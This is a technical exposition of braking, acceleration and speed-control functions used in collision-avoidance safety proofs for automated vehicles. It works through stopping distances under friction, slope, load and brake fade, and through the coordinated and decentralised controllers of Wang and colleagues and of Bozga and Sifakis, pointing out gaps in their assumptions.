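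The same extra argument works for the gradual response described by the brake-lag equation. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026), which simulates automatic emergency braking, uses this equation for the deceleration and notes that the lag adds significantly to the stopping distance. For a long stop, the added distance is close to the time constant multiplied by the speed, so a time constant of 0.2 s adds about 6 m at 30 m/s.

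Where commands take effect only after a fixed delay, the car's state also includes the commands that have been issued but have not yet taken effect. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) simulates an automated truck with a delay of 0.5 s behind a vehicle that brakes hard to a stop. The truck had to keep a gap of at least 3 m plus two seconds' travel at its current speed. It failed to do so with a controller designed without regard to the delay. A second controller kept the required gap by using the commands of the last half second to predict the truck's state half a second ahead. In this test, it also received the lead vehicle's planned acceleration by radio. Its safety guarantee depends on the gap being safe during the first half second, when earlier commands still determine the truck's motion.

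B can sometimes depend on speed alone if it is long enough to include the delay again in every control period. For the car with a half-second delay and a control period of one second, B(v) = 0.5v + v²/8 satisfies the one-step condition. From 30 m/s it gives 127.5 m, while the car needs only 71.25 m. If the control period is shorter than the delay, no such function exists, because the car can travel for a whole period without slowing down. The condition would then require Δd + B(v) ≤ B(v), which is impossible.

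Adding the brake state moves the abstraction back towards the dynamic model, because the controller needs more information about the car. But it needs only one extra number, which the car can usually supply. The proof still doesn't have to model how the brakes produce their force.

### Friction, slope, load and brake temperature

The achievable deceleration also depends on the road and the condition of the car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, work through these influences for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of formulas for safe distances. A slope slightly reduces the load on the tyres, and on the way down gravity also pulls the car forward. If the brakes can produce a total force K on a car of mass m and the friction coefficient is μ, the deceleration on a downhill slope of angle θ is roughly

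a = min(K/m, μg cos θ) − g sin θ,

where g is 9.8 m/s².

The table applies this to stops from 30 m/s (108 km/h) with no brake delay. The friction values are illustrative assumptions. The car has a mass of 1,500 kg, and its brakes are just strong enough to use all the grip of the dry road when the car is empty.

| Conditions | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level, friction 0.8 | 7.84 | 57 |
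| Wet and level, friction 0.5 | 4.90 | 92 |
| Snow, level, friction 0.2 | 1.96 | 230 |
| Dry, 10 per cent downhill | 6.83 | 66 |
| Snow, 10 per cent downhill | 0.98 | 461 |
| Dry and level, 400 kg of load | 6.19 | 73 |
| Dry and level, hot brakes | 5.88 | 77 |
| Dry, 10 per cent downhill, loaded, hot brakes | 3.67 | 123 |

The hill lengthens the stop by 15 per cent on the dry road but doubles it on snow, so the effects do not simply add up. Gravity reduces the deceleration by the same amount on both surfaces, but on snow there is much less deceleration to begin with.

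Load affects stopping distance only if the brakes, rather than the tyres' grip, limit the braking force. *Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) approximates the greatest braking force of an all-wheel-drive car as the product of brake efficiency, friction and weight. Dividing this force by the car's mass cancels the mass, so a heavier car stops in about the same distance. The loaded car in the table needs a longer distance because its brakes can no longer use all the grip. On snow, the same load would make no difference because the brakes could still use all the grip.

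Brakes lose force when hot, an effect called fade. The table assumes that hot brakes keep 75 per cent of their force, a figure taken from *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the brake approval rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Testers heat the brakes by applying them 15 times, once every 45 seconds, halving the car's speed each time. The brakes must then deliver at least 75 per cent of the prescribed performance and at least 60 per cent of what the same car achieved with cold brakes.

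For each row, v²/(2a) is a valid braking function if the conditions last for the whole stop. Koopman and colleagues are especially concerned about conditions that change during hard braking. Suppose the car starts to brake on the dry road with 57 m free and meets snow after 20 m. It is then travelling at 24.2 m/s and needs another 150 m to stop, but has only 37 m. B therefore has to account for all the road the car will brake on, including the road it is on when braking begins.

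### Bends and swerves

Under the friction circle, a car needs more distance to stop in a bend. A car travelling at 20 m/s around a bend with a radius of 80 m needs a sideways acceleration of 20²/80 = 5 m/s². With friction of 0.8, the limit on combined acceleration is 7.84 m/s², which leaves √(7.84² − 5²) = 6.04 m/s² for braking. At that rate the car stops in 33.1 m, compared with 25.5 m on a straight road.

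The figure of 33.1 m is pessimistic, because the car needs less grip for steering as it slows down. If it always uses all the remaining grip to brake, its squared speed u = v² changes with the distance s according to

du/ds = −2√((μg)² − u²/R²),

where R is the radius of the bend. Solving this for the distance at which u reaches zero gives

B(v) = (R/2) · arcsin(v²/(μgR)).

For the example, the result is 27.7 m. This function is zero at rest, strictly increasing and additive. It is defined only for speeds up to √(μgR), here 25 m/s, because above that speed the car cannot follow the bend even without braking. A controller that cannot balance braking and steering so precisely should use the 33.1 m value.

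Koopman and colleagues add that a banked curve can increase or reduce the grip, depending on which way it tilts.

A controller based on B(v) does not rely on swerving, although swerving can take much less road than stopping. Moving 2 m sideways at 7.84 m/s² takes 0.71 s, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheels and to straighten up afterwards. A car at 30 m/s covers 21 m in that time but needs 57 m to stop. The swerving distance is proportional to speed and the stopping distance to speed squared, so by this calculation the swerve is shorter above about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

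*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses this advantage to derive shorter following distances at high speeds, and keeps the braking distance at low speeds. However, a proof that relies on swerving must show that there is free space beside the car. A proof based on the braking function doesn't need this step, but it requires larger gaps. It also cannot show that a car can avoid an obstacle that appears closer than B(v), even if the next lane is empty.

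### The official stopping distance

The limit that UNECE sets for cold brakes, 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres with v in km/h, is already a stopping distance that depends only on speed. With v in metres per second, it becomes

0.36v + v²/12.86.

The regulation already has several braking functions for different conditions. For hot brakes, the limit on stopping distance is 0.1v + 0.0080v², which allows a car 90 m to stop from 100 km/h instead of 70 m. For tests at higher speeds, up to 160 km/h and with the engine connected, the limit is 0.1v + 0.0067v². After a partial brake failure, the minimum deceleration is 2.44 m/s², at which a car needs 158 m to stop from 100 km/h even without any delay.

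These formulas cannot serve as braking functions unchanged because they have the same flaw as the brake-delay example. The first term of the cold-brake formula corresponds to a delay of 0.36 s. That is plausible for real brakes, since the regulation gives them up to 0.6 s to reach the prescribed force in an emergency, and a force that rises evenly over 0.6 s adds about as much stopping distance as a delay of 0.3 s. A car that just meets the limit with a 0.36 s delay uses 55 m to slow from 100 to 50 km/h, which leaves 15 m of the 70 m allowed. But the formula gives 20 m for 50 km/h because it counts the delay again. A proof that uses the formula would have to drop the first term once the brakes grip.

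The formula is not an upper bound for everyday driving either. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* sets the same 70 m limit. Testers make six stops on a surface with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 and a gradient of no more than 1 per cent, starting with the brakes between 65 and 100 °C. A safety proof needs a distance that covers every stop, but the car passes this test if at least one of the six is within the limit.

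Both sets of rules cover the effect of load by testing the car fully loaded and lightly loaded. The international test method *Passenger cars — Stopping distance at straight-line braking with ABS* also sets conditions for the track, tyres, load and brake-disc temperature. Such controls make cars comparable, but the results apply only under those conditions. From 30 m/s, the official formula gives a stopping distance of 81 m, while the wet-road stop in the table takes 92 m, not counting any brake delay.

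### One function or several

To handle varying conditions, developers can choose a single B for the worst combination in the operational design domain, the range of roads, weather and speeds the system is designed for. The proof then doesn't depend on the current grip or load, but the vehicle must always allow for the longest braking distance and therefore drive more slowly. Suppose the next 100 m of road is known to be free. With the dry-road function from the table, the vehicle may travel at up to 39.6 m/s, which is above most speed limits. If the domain includes snow on a 10 per cent descent, the maximum is only 14.0 m/s (50 km/h), even on a dry summer day. If the developers exclude snow and hills but keep wet roads, the maximum is 31.3 m/s.

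The alternative is to index B by conditions and use a separate function for each set. Koopman and colleagues propose this approach and call each set a micro operational design domain. Each has fixed bounds on quantities such as friction and slope, and developers prove safety for the worst case within those bounds. In their example, two cars follow each other at 25 m/s, and the safe gap depends on how hard each can brake. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the gap is 40.5 m. If the rear car might brake at only 0.05 g on ice while the front car has excellent grip, the gap rises to 727 m. They argue that nobody would accept such a gap on an ordinary road, so using a single worst case for all conditions is impractical.

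Switching between functions requires a separate check, because B can jump while the speed stays the same. A car that satisfies B(v) ≤ F on dry asphalt may violate it the moment it reaches snow, so the controller has to prepare for the change in advance. If 60 m are free beyond the edge of the snow, the car may reach the edge at no more than 15.3 m/s, and from 30 m/s it must begin to slow down at least 42 m before the edge. Koopman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car slows down before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

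The car must also determine which set of conditions applies. A weather service can report the average state of a road, but stopping depends on the strips of surface the tyres touch, and one car may brake on a cleared track while another, slightly to the side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues accept that the choice of conditions remains probabilistic. Their proof covers the car's behaviour once it has chosen the correct set, and they suggest that the car could brake occasionally to check that its brakes still work as well as assumed.

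## Functions for achievable speed change

A braking function lets a controller decide when it must slow down, but not when it may speed up. Accelerating uses up road and lengthens the stopping distance, so the controller must account for both effects before it issues the command. The 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues uses the distance a car needs to reach a chosen speed, while the 2024 paper by Bozga and Sifakis uses the speed change a car can achieve in a fixed time.

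### Accelerating within the free distance

The accelerating function A(V, v) is the distance the car travels while speeding up from V to v, where v may not exceed a limit speed set for the car. Like B, it is zero if the two speeds are equal, and it is additive. It increases with the target speed v. For a constant acceleration a,

A(V, v) = (v² − V²)/(2a).

Suppose the car is travelling at speed V with a free distance F before a stationary obstacle. If it accelerates to v and then brakes to a stop, it covers A(V, v) + B(v). The highest speed it can safely reach, v_M, is the one at which this total equals F:

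(v² − V²)/(2a) + v²/(2b) = F.

Multiplying by 2ab gives (a + b)v² − bV² = 2abF, so

v_M = √((2abF + bV²)/(a + b)).

The paper misprints A in this derivation, with v in place of V in one term, but its final formula is correct. v_M is at least V whenever B(V) ≤ F, so v_M always exists for a car that can still stop. If v_M is above the limit speed, the car accelerates to the limit, holds it, and brakes later.

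A car travelling at 20 m/s with 200 m free ahead and a = b = 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop, so it can accelerate before braking. The formula gives a peak speed of v_M = √600 ≈ 24.5 m/s. The car covers 50 m while accelerating to that speed and 150 m while braking to a stop.

Wang and colleagues prove that accelerating and then braking takes less time than holding the speed and then braking. By additivity, the car brakes from 20 m/s to rest over the last 100 m in both cases, so the policies differ only in the first 100 m. A car that accelerates and then brakes back to 20 m/s is faster than 20 m/s throughout that stretch and covers it in 4.5 seconds, while a car that holds 20 m/s takes 5 seconds. Braking first and then accelerating back to 20 m/s would take 5.9 seconds.

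The proof compares these three patterns and treats other policies as combinations of them. Another approach is to compare the speeds at each point of the road. After x metres, the car can be travelling at no more than √(V² + 2ax), the speed it would reach by accelerating all the way. It also must not exceed √(2b(F − x)), the highest speed from which it can still stop. Accelerating and then braking keeps the car at the lower of these two speeds everywhere, so no safe policy is faster at any point. The car therefore starts to brake with no margin left, so B has to include any delay in the brakes.

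### Speed levels with precomputed thresholds

For more complicated functions, finding v_M while driving may take too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore let the car cruise only at a fixed set of speeds, and calculate in advance how much free distance each change of speed requires. Their table has eight levels, 4 m/s apart, for a = b = 2 m/s². These are six of them:

| Level (m/s) | Distance to reach it from the level below (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Free distance needed to accelerate to it (m) |
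|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 16 | 28 | 64 | 92 |
| 20 | 36 | 100 | 136 |
| 24 | 44 | 144 | 188 |
| 32 | 60 | 256 | 316 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. A car at 20 m/s keeps its speed while its free distance is between 100 and 188 m. At 188 m it accelerates to 24 m/s, which takes 44 m and leaves the 144 m it now needs to stop. If the free distance shrinks to 100 m, the car brakes to 16 m/s, which takes 36 m and leaves the 64 m it needs to stop from that speed.

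A car that cruises only at fixed speed levels sometimes drives slower than it safely could. With 150 m free, a car at 20 m/s could accelerate to 22.4 m/s and still stop, but this controller doesn't let it accelerate until 188 m are free. Spacing the levels more closely reduces this loss of speed.

The scheme so far assumes that the current free distance is always available to the controller. In practice, a sensor measures it every T seconds, and the car moves between measurements. The paper's synchronous controller therefore increases every threshold by the distance the car could cover in one period at top speed. With a top speed of 32 m/s and a period of 0.02 s, that is 0.64 m. The controller brakes from 20 m/s when the latest measurement is between 100.64 and 101.28 m. As long as the obstacle does not move towards the car, the measurement cannot fall by more than 0.64 m in one period, so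 it cannot skip this interval.

A second, asynchronous controller handles measurements that arrive at irregular times. Between measurements, it subtracts the distance the car has travelled from the measured distance to the obstacle. It calculates the distance travelled as speed multiplied by time while cruising, and uses the value of A or B after each change of speed. This assumes the obstacle stays still until the next measurement, which is safe if the obstacle is stationary or moving away.

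### Simulations behind a car that keeps changing speed

Wang and colleagues tested both controllers in Carla, an open-source driving simulator. The controlled car followed another car whose speed rose and fell between 0 and 28 m/s in a regular cycle. The controlled car started from rest, 5 m behind, with a limit speed of 32 m/s and the acceleration and braking rates from the table. In the first series of tests, the free distance was the gap between the cars, as if the front car could stop instantly at any moment.

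The table gives the smallest gap for the synchronous controller.

| Change | Front car's cycle (s) | Smallest gap before (m) | Smallest gap after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two speed levels to eight | 20 | 60.49 | 33.32 |
| From a sensing period of 0.1 s to 10 s | 20 | 34.16 | 12.30 |
| Counting the front car's braking distance | 20 | 33.32 | 17.29 |
| Counting the front car's braking distance | 30 | 20.11 | 11.26 |

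Wang and colleagues treat a small gap as good because the cars take up less road. More levels let the car follow more closely, as expected, but the benefit soon ran out, since the speed curves for six and eight levels were almost identical. The asynchronous controller gave similar gaps, 57.61 m with two levels and 33.02 m with eight. When the front car's cycle lengthened from 10 to 30 seconds, the smallest gap fell from 57.27 to 20.11 m, because the following car had more time to adjust.

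With a ten-second sensing period, the controller acted on old measurements and the gap swung between 12.30 and 161.60 m, so the small gap reported for this run is not an improvement. The safety proof does not cover this run because it assumes that the car cannot pass a braking threshold between two measurements. At 20 m/s, the car covers 200 m in ten seconds, twice its stopping distance. The paper's rule would also have added 320 m to every threshold, and the car would then never have accelerated at the reported gaps, so the simulation cannot have applied the rule in this run. With the asynchronous controller, a longer sensing period made the gap considerably larger, which is the cautious response to missing information.

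In the second series, Wang and colleagues added the front car's braking distance to the free distance, since a moving car cannot stop instantly. They assumed that the front car brakes at 5 m/s², so a front car at 20 m/s adds 40 m. This nearly halved the smallest gap, but the controller needs the front car's speed, and the front car must not brake harder than assumed. The front car's deceleration stayed at or below 2.9 m/s² in the 30-second cycle but reached 8.8 m/s² in the 10-second cycle, so the safety argument does not apply to the 10-second cycle.

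The simulated car accelerated and braked at the same constant 2 m/s² assumed in the thresholds. The tests therefore checked the control logic but not how well A and B would describe a real car.

### The speed-control function

A controller that decides again only when the car reaches the next speed level can wait several seconds between decisions. In their 2022 paper, Bozga and Sifakis instead let the controller decide after every fixed period, as in the stationary-queue example, where it has three options. They call this policy greedy because it always takes the fastest safe option. A "lazy" policy that leaves some of the free distance unused is equally safe but takes longer. The greedy policy comes closer to the shortest possible travel time when the controller can choose from more rates between full braking and full acceleration.

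The speed-control function C(v, VL) in the 2024 paper extends this approach to several speed limits at once. Its inputs are the current speed v and a list VL of pairs (dᵢ, Vᵢ), where the limit Vᵢ begins dᵢ metres ahead and applies until the next one. The first pair has a distance of zero, so it gives the limit at the car's current position. A stop line or the back of another car is treated as a limit of zero. The output is a pair (Δv, Δd), where Δv is the greatest speed change the car can achieve in the next period Δt while respecting the limits, and Δd is the distance it travels in that time. Δv is negative if the car has to brake.

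C has a value only if the car can still slow down in time for every limit on the list:

B(v) ≤ dᵢ + B(Vᵢ) for every i.

This is the controllability condition, which applies the test for a single speed limit to the whole list. If the only limit is an obstacle at distance F, the condition becomes B(v) ≤ F.

The output has to meet conditions of its own. After travelling Δd, the car must obey the limit that applies where it now is. For every limit still ahead, it must remain controllable:

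Δd + B(v + Δv) ≤ dᵢ + B(Vᵢ).

It must also not have passed a point where the limit is zero. If these conditions hold, C has a value again in the next period, unless a new limit appears too close ahead.

### An example with three speed limits

The 2024 paper illustrates the function with an example in which the speed limit is 100 km/h at the car's position and 50 km/h from 40 m ahead, and the car must stop at 140 m. The car can brake at up to 3.4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², and the period is one second.

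The braking function for this example assumes that the car keeps a constant deceleration for each whole period. It brakes at 3.4 m/s² until the last period, when it brakes just hard enough to come to rest at the end. This makes the stopping distance slightly longer than v²/(2b), by at most 0.43 m. From 50 km/h it is 28.5 m, and from 100 km/h it is 113.7 m. At the start, the three limits therefore require B(v) to be at most

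- 0 + 113.7 = 113.7 m for the limit of 100 km/h,
- 40 + 28.5 = 68.5 m for the limit of 50 km/h,
- 140 + 0 = 140 m for the stop.

The limit of 50 km/h is the strictest. The next table applies it to the paper's three starting speeds.

| Starting speed | Stopping distance (m) | Distance in one second of full acceleration, plus the new stopping distance (m) | Greatest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
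| 30 km/h | 10.6 | 9.6 + 17.5 = 27.1 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 km/h | 41.0 | 17.9 + 54.4 = 72.3 | 1.86 m/s² |
| 90 km/h | 92.3 | not applicable | none, C has no value |

At 90 km/h the car obeys the current limit and could stop within 140 m. But it needs 64 m to slow to 50 km/h and has only 40 m before the sign. Even if it brakes fully at once, it passes the sign at about 68 km/h. The highest speed from which it can still comply in 40 m is just over 77 km/h, so a controller can keep the car at 90 km/h only if it receives information about the sign at least 64 m in advance.

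At 60 km/h the car is controllable, with 27.5 m to spare. A second of full acceleration would take it to 69 km/h, and the total of 72.3 m would exceed the permitted 68.5 m. Setting the total equal to 68.5 m gives the greatest permitted acceleration, 1.86 m/s², which takes the car to 66.7 km/h over 17.6 m. So C returns a speed change of 1.86 m/s and a distance of 17.6 m.

Applying C again every second shows how such a car would drive. After the first second it has no margin left, so it brakes fully for two seconds. It passes the sign at just under 50 km/h but has slowed to 42 km/h when the period ends. It then accelerates back to 50 km/h, holds that speed for three seconds, and brakes to a stop exactly at 140 m, 12 seconds after the start. The ride is uncomfortable and gains very little. A car that slowed evenly from 60 to 50 km/h before the sign, at about 1.1 m/s², and then held its speed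 would be only 1.5 m behind after four seconds.

The drop to 42 km/h comes from the example's definition of C, which requires Δd + B(v + Δv) ≤ dᵢ + B(Vᵢ) even when the car passes the sign during the period. The general conditions constrain only the speed at the end of the period, so another version of C could let the car pass the sign at 53 km/h and slow to 50 km/h before the next check. A shorter period would reduce both effects.

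### What A and C hide, and how to measure them

Neither A nor C explicitly models the engine or gearbox. A gear change during acceleration makes A longer or the speed change in C smaller. Like B for braking, A does not specify how comfortable the acceleration is, including its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). C leaves less freedom because both speed and distance must be correct at the end of each period.

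Errors in the two functions have different consequences. An engine weaker than expected can make a car less safe. Suppose a car at 20 m/s has 188 m free and starts to accelerate to 24 m/s, but accelerates at only 1.5 m/s² instead of the expected 2 m/s². The synchronous controller of 2020 waits until the car has reached its target speed. By then the car has travelled 59 m instead of 44 m, so it has 129 m left but needs 144 m to stop. If the obstacle is stationary, the car hits it at about 28 km/h.

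With C, a car whose engine is too weak gains less speed and covers less distance by the end of the period, which leaves a larger margin before the next limit. A car that gains more speed than commanded, for instance downhill, is dangerous. If the car in the example gained 2.5 m/s instead of 1.86 m/s in the first second, it would pass the sign at about 53 km/h even with full braking afterwards.

A is easier to measure. A tester can accelerate the car once from rest to its top speed and record the distance S(v) at which it reaches each speed v. By additivity, A(V, v) = S(v) − S(V). As with braking, additivity fails if each new acceleration starts with a delay, which a single continuous run would not show. For the eight-level controller, a tester can avoid this by measuring each of the eight steps from one level to the next separately.

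Measuring C takes more work. A tester does not have to try every combination of speed limits, because the limits only restrict which speed changes the controller may choose, and the controller can check them with B. But the tester needs to know what speed change each command achieves within one period from each starting speed. If acceleration depends on speed alone, the run from rest already gives the full acceleration at speed v, which is v/S′(v), where S′ is the slope of S. Gentler commands need further tests. The result may also depend on the current gear and on whether the car was just accelerating or braking. The car in the example switches instantly from accelerating at 1.86 m/s² to braking at 3.4 m/s², which a real car cannot do.

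Bozga and Sifakis wrote in 2022 that the period must be long enough for the car to produce the commanded effect, and that a long period can make driving jerky but never unsafe. Their 2024 safety proof, however, assumes a short period, at most 0.2 s if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h. In that time even full braking slows the car by only 0.7 m/s, and any delay in the car's response takes up a large share of the period.

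In return, C can be used to predict time. The 2024 controller applies it repeatedly, as in the example, to estimate how long the car will take to clear a junction, and enters only if an approaching car would still have room to stop. This makes a weak engine a hazard again. A car that has to travel 15 m from rest needs 3.5 seconds at 2.5 m/s² and 3.9 seconds at 2 m/s². In the extra time, a car approaching at 50 km/h comes almost 6 m closer than the controller had allowed for. Overstating the car's acceleration in C is therefore hazardous at a junction, although it is harmless before a speed limit.

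## How collision avoidance is proved from the two functions

The general safety proofs use only the conditions that B and C satisfy, so they do not depend on a particular formula for either function. Each proof is an induction over time, like the one for the stationary queue. The 2020 proof covers a single car. The 2022 proof covers any number of vehicles with a central coordinator, and the 2024 proof does the same without one.

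### One car in a lane

Let v and F be the car's speed and free distance now, and v′ and F′ their values a moment later. Wang and colleagues prove that the car never collides if B(v) ≤ F at the start and the controller can always choose the next speed so that

F − F′ ≤ B(v) − B(v′).

The left-hand side is the free distance lost in that moment, and the right-hand side is the reduction in stopping distance. Rearranging gives

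F − B(v) ≤ F′ − B(v′),

so the margin between the free distance and the stopping distance does not shrink. It starts at zero or more and therefore never becomes negative.

Braking always satisfies the condition if the obstacle does not approach. A car that slows from v to v′ covers a distance of B(v) − B(v′), by additivity. The free distance falls by this amount if the obstacle stands still and by less if it moves away.

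A car that accelerates towards a stationary obstacle violates the inequality, because its stopping distance grows as it gets closer. This is safe as long as the controller checks before accelerating that B(v′) ≤ F′ will hold afterwards, so that the car can still brake in time.

The proof fails if the free distance shrinks for some other reason. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² stops after 25 m and 2.5 seconds. If it has exactly 25 m free and the obstacle rolls towards it at 2 m/s, they collide. A vehicle moving in the same direction can also change lanes and pull in 15 m ahead, which cuts the free distance to 15 m at once. Wang and colleagues consider a single lane, where no vehicle can pull in. A proof for ordinary traffic has to show that other vehicles stay off the road the car needs to stop.

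### A coordinator that allocates the road

In the 2022 scheme of Bozga and Sifakis, the central coordinator gives each vehicle a free distance F along its route. The vehicle moves for one period and reports its new position and speed, and the coordinator allocates the next free distance. The invariant has two parts:

- every vehicle can stop within its free distance, so B(v) ≤ F;
- no two free stretches overlap or enter the same junction.

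Suppose both parts hold, and one of the cars is travelling at 15 m/s with 60 m free ahead. It brakes at 3.4 m/s² and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², and its controller chooses once a second whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. If the car accelerated for the next second, it would cover 16.3 m and then need another 45.0 m to stop, which is more than the 60 m available. It can hold its speed, because it would cover 15 m and then need only 33.1 m to stop.

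After that second, 45 m of the old stretch remain, which is enough to stop. They cannot overlap with another vehicle's stretch, because the original 60 m did not. The coordinator's contract requires it to allocate at least these 45 m again without creating an overlap, so both parts of the invariant hold at the start of the next cycle. The same reasoning applies to each vehicle, so the proof works for any number of vehicles.

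The coordinator works out each car's free stretch from the traffic rules. For example, a car approaching a stop sign must be able to stop before it, so its free stretch may not extend beyond the sign. The stretch also may not extend beyond the vehicle ahead. The coordinator applies every relevant rule and chooses the nearest of the resulting end points. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and a fixed order of the entries settles ties.

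Bozga and Sifakis prove that these rules never move the end of a stretch backwards and never make two stretches overlap. They leave traffic lights out of this proof because lights need further assumptions about timing.

The rules do not prevent gridlock. If a ring of roads has four junctions, and each of the four connecting roads holds six cars, 28 cars can fill the ring so that none can move, so the coordinator has to admit fewer than 28. Bozga and Sifakis tried the scheme in small simulations with 5 and 18 vehicles.

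*Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) describes an earlier proof for lane changes on motorways that also relies on keeping cars' braking distances apart. Its invariant is that no two of these distances intersect.

### Following a point on the road

The coordinator needs the position, speed and route of every vehicle, and every vehicle has to obey it. In their 2024 paper, Bozga and Sifakis use no coordinator. Each car determines its own free space from what it can see and from the priority rules.

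The controller uses one basic policy, *follow*, in every situation. Given a point p on the route, it drives the car towards p as fast as it safely can without passing p. It lists the speed limits between the car and p, adds a limit of zero at p, and passes the list to C. The policy can issue a command only if the controllability condition holds for this list, which means that the car obeys the current limit, can slow down in time for every limit before p, and can stop at p. The conditions on C ensure that this is still true after the car has moved, so the policy can issue another command in the next period, as long as p does not move back towards the car. On a road without junctions, *follow* is the whole policy, and p is the position of the nearest vehicle ahead, or of the imaginary vehicle at the end of the view.

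Merges and crossings also require the controller to predict how long the car will take to cover a given distance. The controller simulates *follow* by applying C repeatedly, and counts the periods until the car has covered that distance. The simulation treats p as fixed, so if p is a vehicle that drives on in the meantime, the car should arrive no later than predicted.

The controller approaches each merge or crossing in two phases. In the caution phase, it follows the position of the sign or light and can always stop there. In the progress phase, it follows the next vehicle beyond the junction and drives through as quickly as it safely can. A clearance condition determines when it may switch from caution to progress.

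### Giving way at a yield sign

At a yield sign, the clearance condition is

Va · t + B(Va) ≤ da.

Here t is the predicted time until the car has passed the sign and covered the critical distance, which is the length of route the sign protects. Va is the speed limit on the main road, and da is the distance from the approaching vehicle to the point where the two routes meet. In time t, a vehicle that obeys the limit travels at most Va · t. The condition ensures the vehicle then still has room to stop.

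Suppose a car is waiting at the sign, the critical distance is 15 m and the speed limit on the main road is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Accelerating at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 3.5 seconds to cover this distance, or 3.6 seconds when rounded up to a whole number of 0.2 s periods. The approaching vehicle travels up to 50.0 m in that time and needs another 28.4 m to stop if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². The car may therefore go if the vehicle is at least 78.4 m away.

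A car already moving does not have to stop at the sign. At 50 km/h and 30 m before the sign, it can still stop there. If it continues instead, it would clear the junction in 3.4 seconds and needs a gap of 75.6 m.

The clearance condition also determines how much of the main road the car must be able to see. If buildings limit the view to 70 m, the controller must assume a car is approaching from that point at 50 km/h, so the condition never holds and the car waits at the sign indefinitely. A human driver would edge forward to see more, but the caution phase does not let the car pass the sign.

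B(Va) must be the stopping distance of the approaching vehicle, which may differ from the waiting car's. In 2022, Bozga and Sifakis gave each vehicle its own braking function, but the 2024 formulas use a single symbol B. An approaching lorry that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 48.2 m to stop from 50 km/h, and a gap of 78.4 m is then almost 20 m too short. So the controller needs a braking function that gives a stopping distance long enough for every vehicle it might meet.

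### Lane changes, traffic lights and all-way stops

The other manoeuvres use the same two phases with different clearance conditions.

| Manoeuvre | When the car may proceed |
|---|---|
| Lane change | The next vehicle behind in the new lane could stop behind the car even from the speed limit. The car could stop behind the next vehicle ahead in that lane. The vehicles directly ahead and behind in the current lane are not changing lanes. |
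| Traffic light | The light is green. Even if it turned yellow at once, the car would reach it before red and clear the junction before the cross traffic gets green. No other vehicle is in the junction, apart from those standing at their entries. |
| All-way stop | The car has stopped at its sign. The junction is clear, and every other waiting vehicle stopped later. |

These conditions can be very conservative. For a lane change at 100 km/h where every vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s², the car needs 113.5 m behind it and 113.5 m in front, so the gap in the new lane must be 227 m. Cars driving two seconds apart at this speed have only 56 m between them.

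At a traffic light, the controller has no information about how much of the green phase is left. Suppose yellow lasts three seconds, all directions then stay red for one second, and the car has to travel 25 m to clear the junction. From rest at 2.5 m/s² this takes 4.5 seconds, but the condition allows only the four seconds of yellow and all-red. The car would never start, however long the light stayed green. To start, it would need a longer all-red phase or reliable information about the green time left.

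The 2024 theorem does not rule out such behaviour because it covers only safety. *Rules of the Road* (2020) proves both safety and progress for a different traffic protocol. In its safety proof, every vehicle always has a safe backup action, and no vehicle may do anything that makes another's backup action unsafe.

### Why the free spaces stay separate

To prove that these policies are safe together, Bozga and Sifakis define how much road each car claims. A car's free space extends to the nearest of these points:

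- the vehicle, sign or light that it is following;
- the point B(V) ahead of the car, where V is the current speed limit;
- for each new limit Vᵢ ahead, the point B(Vᵢ) beyond the sign.

On an empty road with a limit of 50 km/h, the free space is therefore only 28.4 m long. A car is in a safe state if it can stop within its free space and satisfies the conditions of its current phase. In the caution phase, it must not have passed the sign or light, and in the progress phase, the clearance condition must still hold.

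A car in a safe state obeys the speed limit because its stopping distance B(v) is at most its free space, its free space is at most B(V), and B increases with speed.

The next step is to show that no two free spaces overlap. One car cannot be inside another's free space, because the free space ends at the nearest vehicle ahead. Two free spaces could therefore meet only at a merge or a crossing. If a car at a yield sign is in the caution phase, its free space ends at the sign. If it is in the progress phase, the clearance condition implies that da is at least B(Va). The free space of a vehicle on the main road is no longer than B(Va), so it cannot extend past the meeting point. At traffic lights, an overlap would require two conflicting lights to be green or yellow at once. At an all-way stop, it would require each of two cars to have stopped before the other.

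The proof then covers one control period. For each car, the conditions of *follow* continue to hold if the point the car is following does not jump back towards it. Signs do not move, and vehicles do not reverse. Another vehicle could enter the gap only at a merge or crossing, and the clearance conditions rule this out.

The clearance condition must remain true while the car drives through. In one period Δt, the main-road vehicle gets at most Va · Δt closer. The car's remaining travel time falls by at least Δt, so the clearance it needs falls by at least Va · Δt. This step relies on the claim that a car never arrives later because the vehicle ahead has moved on, which Bozga and Sifakis state without a separate proof. The claim is plausible for ordinary cars, but the formal conditions on C do not guarantee it.

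The proof shows that the end of a free space never moves backwards and that each car stays inside its free space throughout the period. Since the free spaces do not overlap, no two cars can collide during the period. Every car is again in a safe state at the end of the period, so the argument repeats for the next one. The theorem is that if all vehicles start in a safe state, they never collide and always obey the traffic rules in the model.

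The written proof works through yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops, but not lane changes. The formal program for lane changes also omits the check that neighbouring vehicles are staying in their lanes, although the accompanying text requires it. The result for lane changes is therefore less complete than the theorem suggests.

### Testing the assumptions

Bozga and Sifakis call their additional assumptions mild, but several of them exclude common traffic situations.

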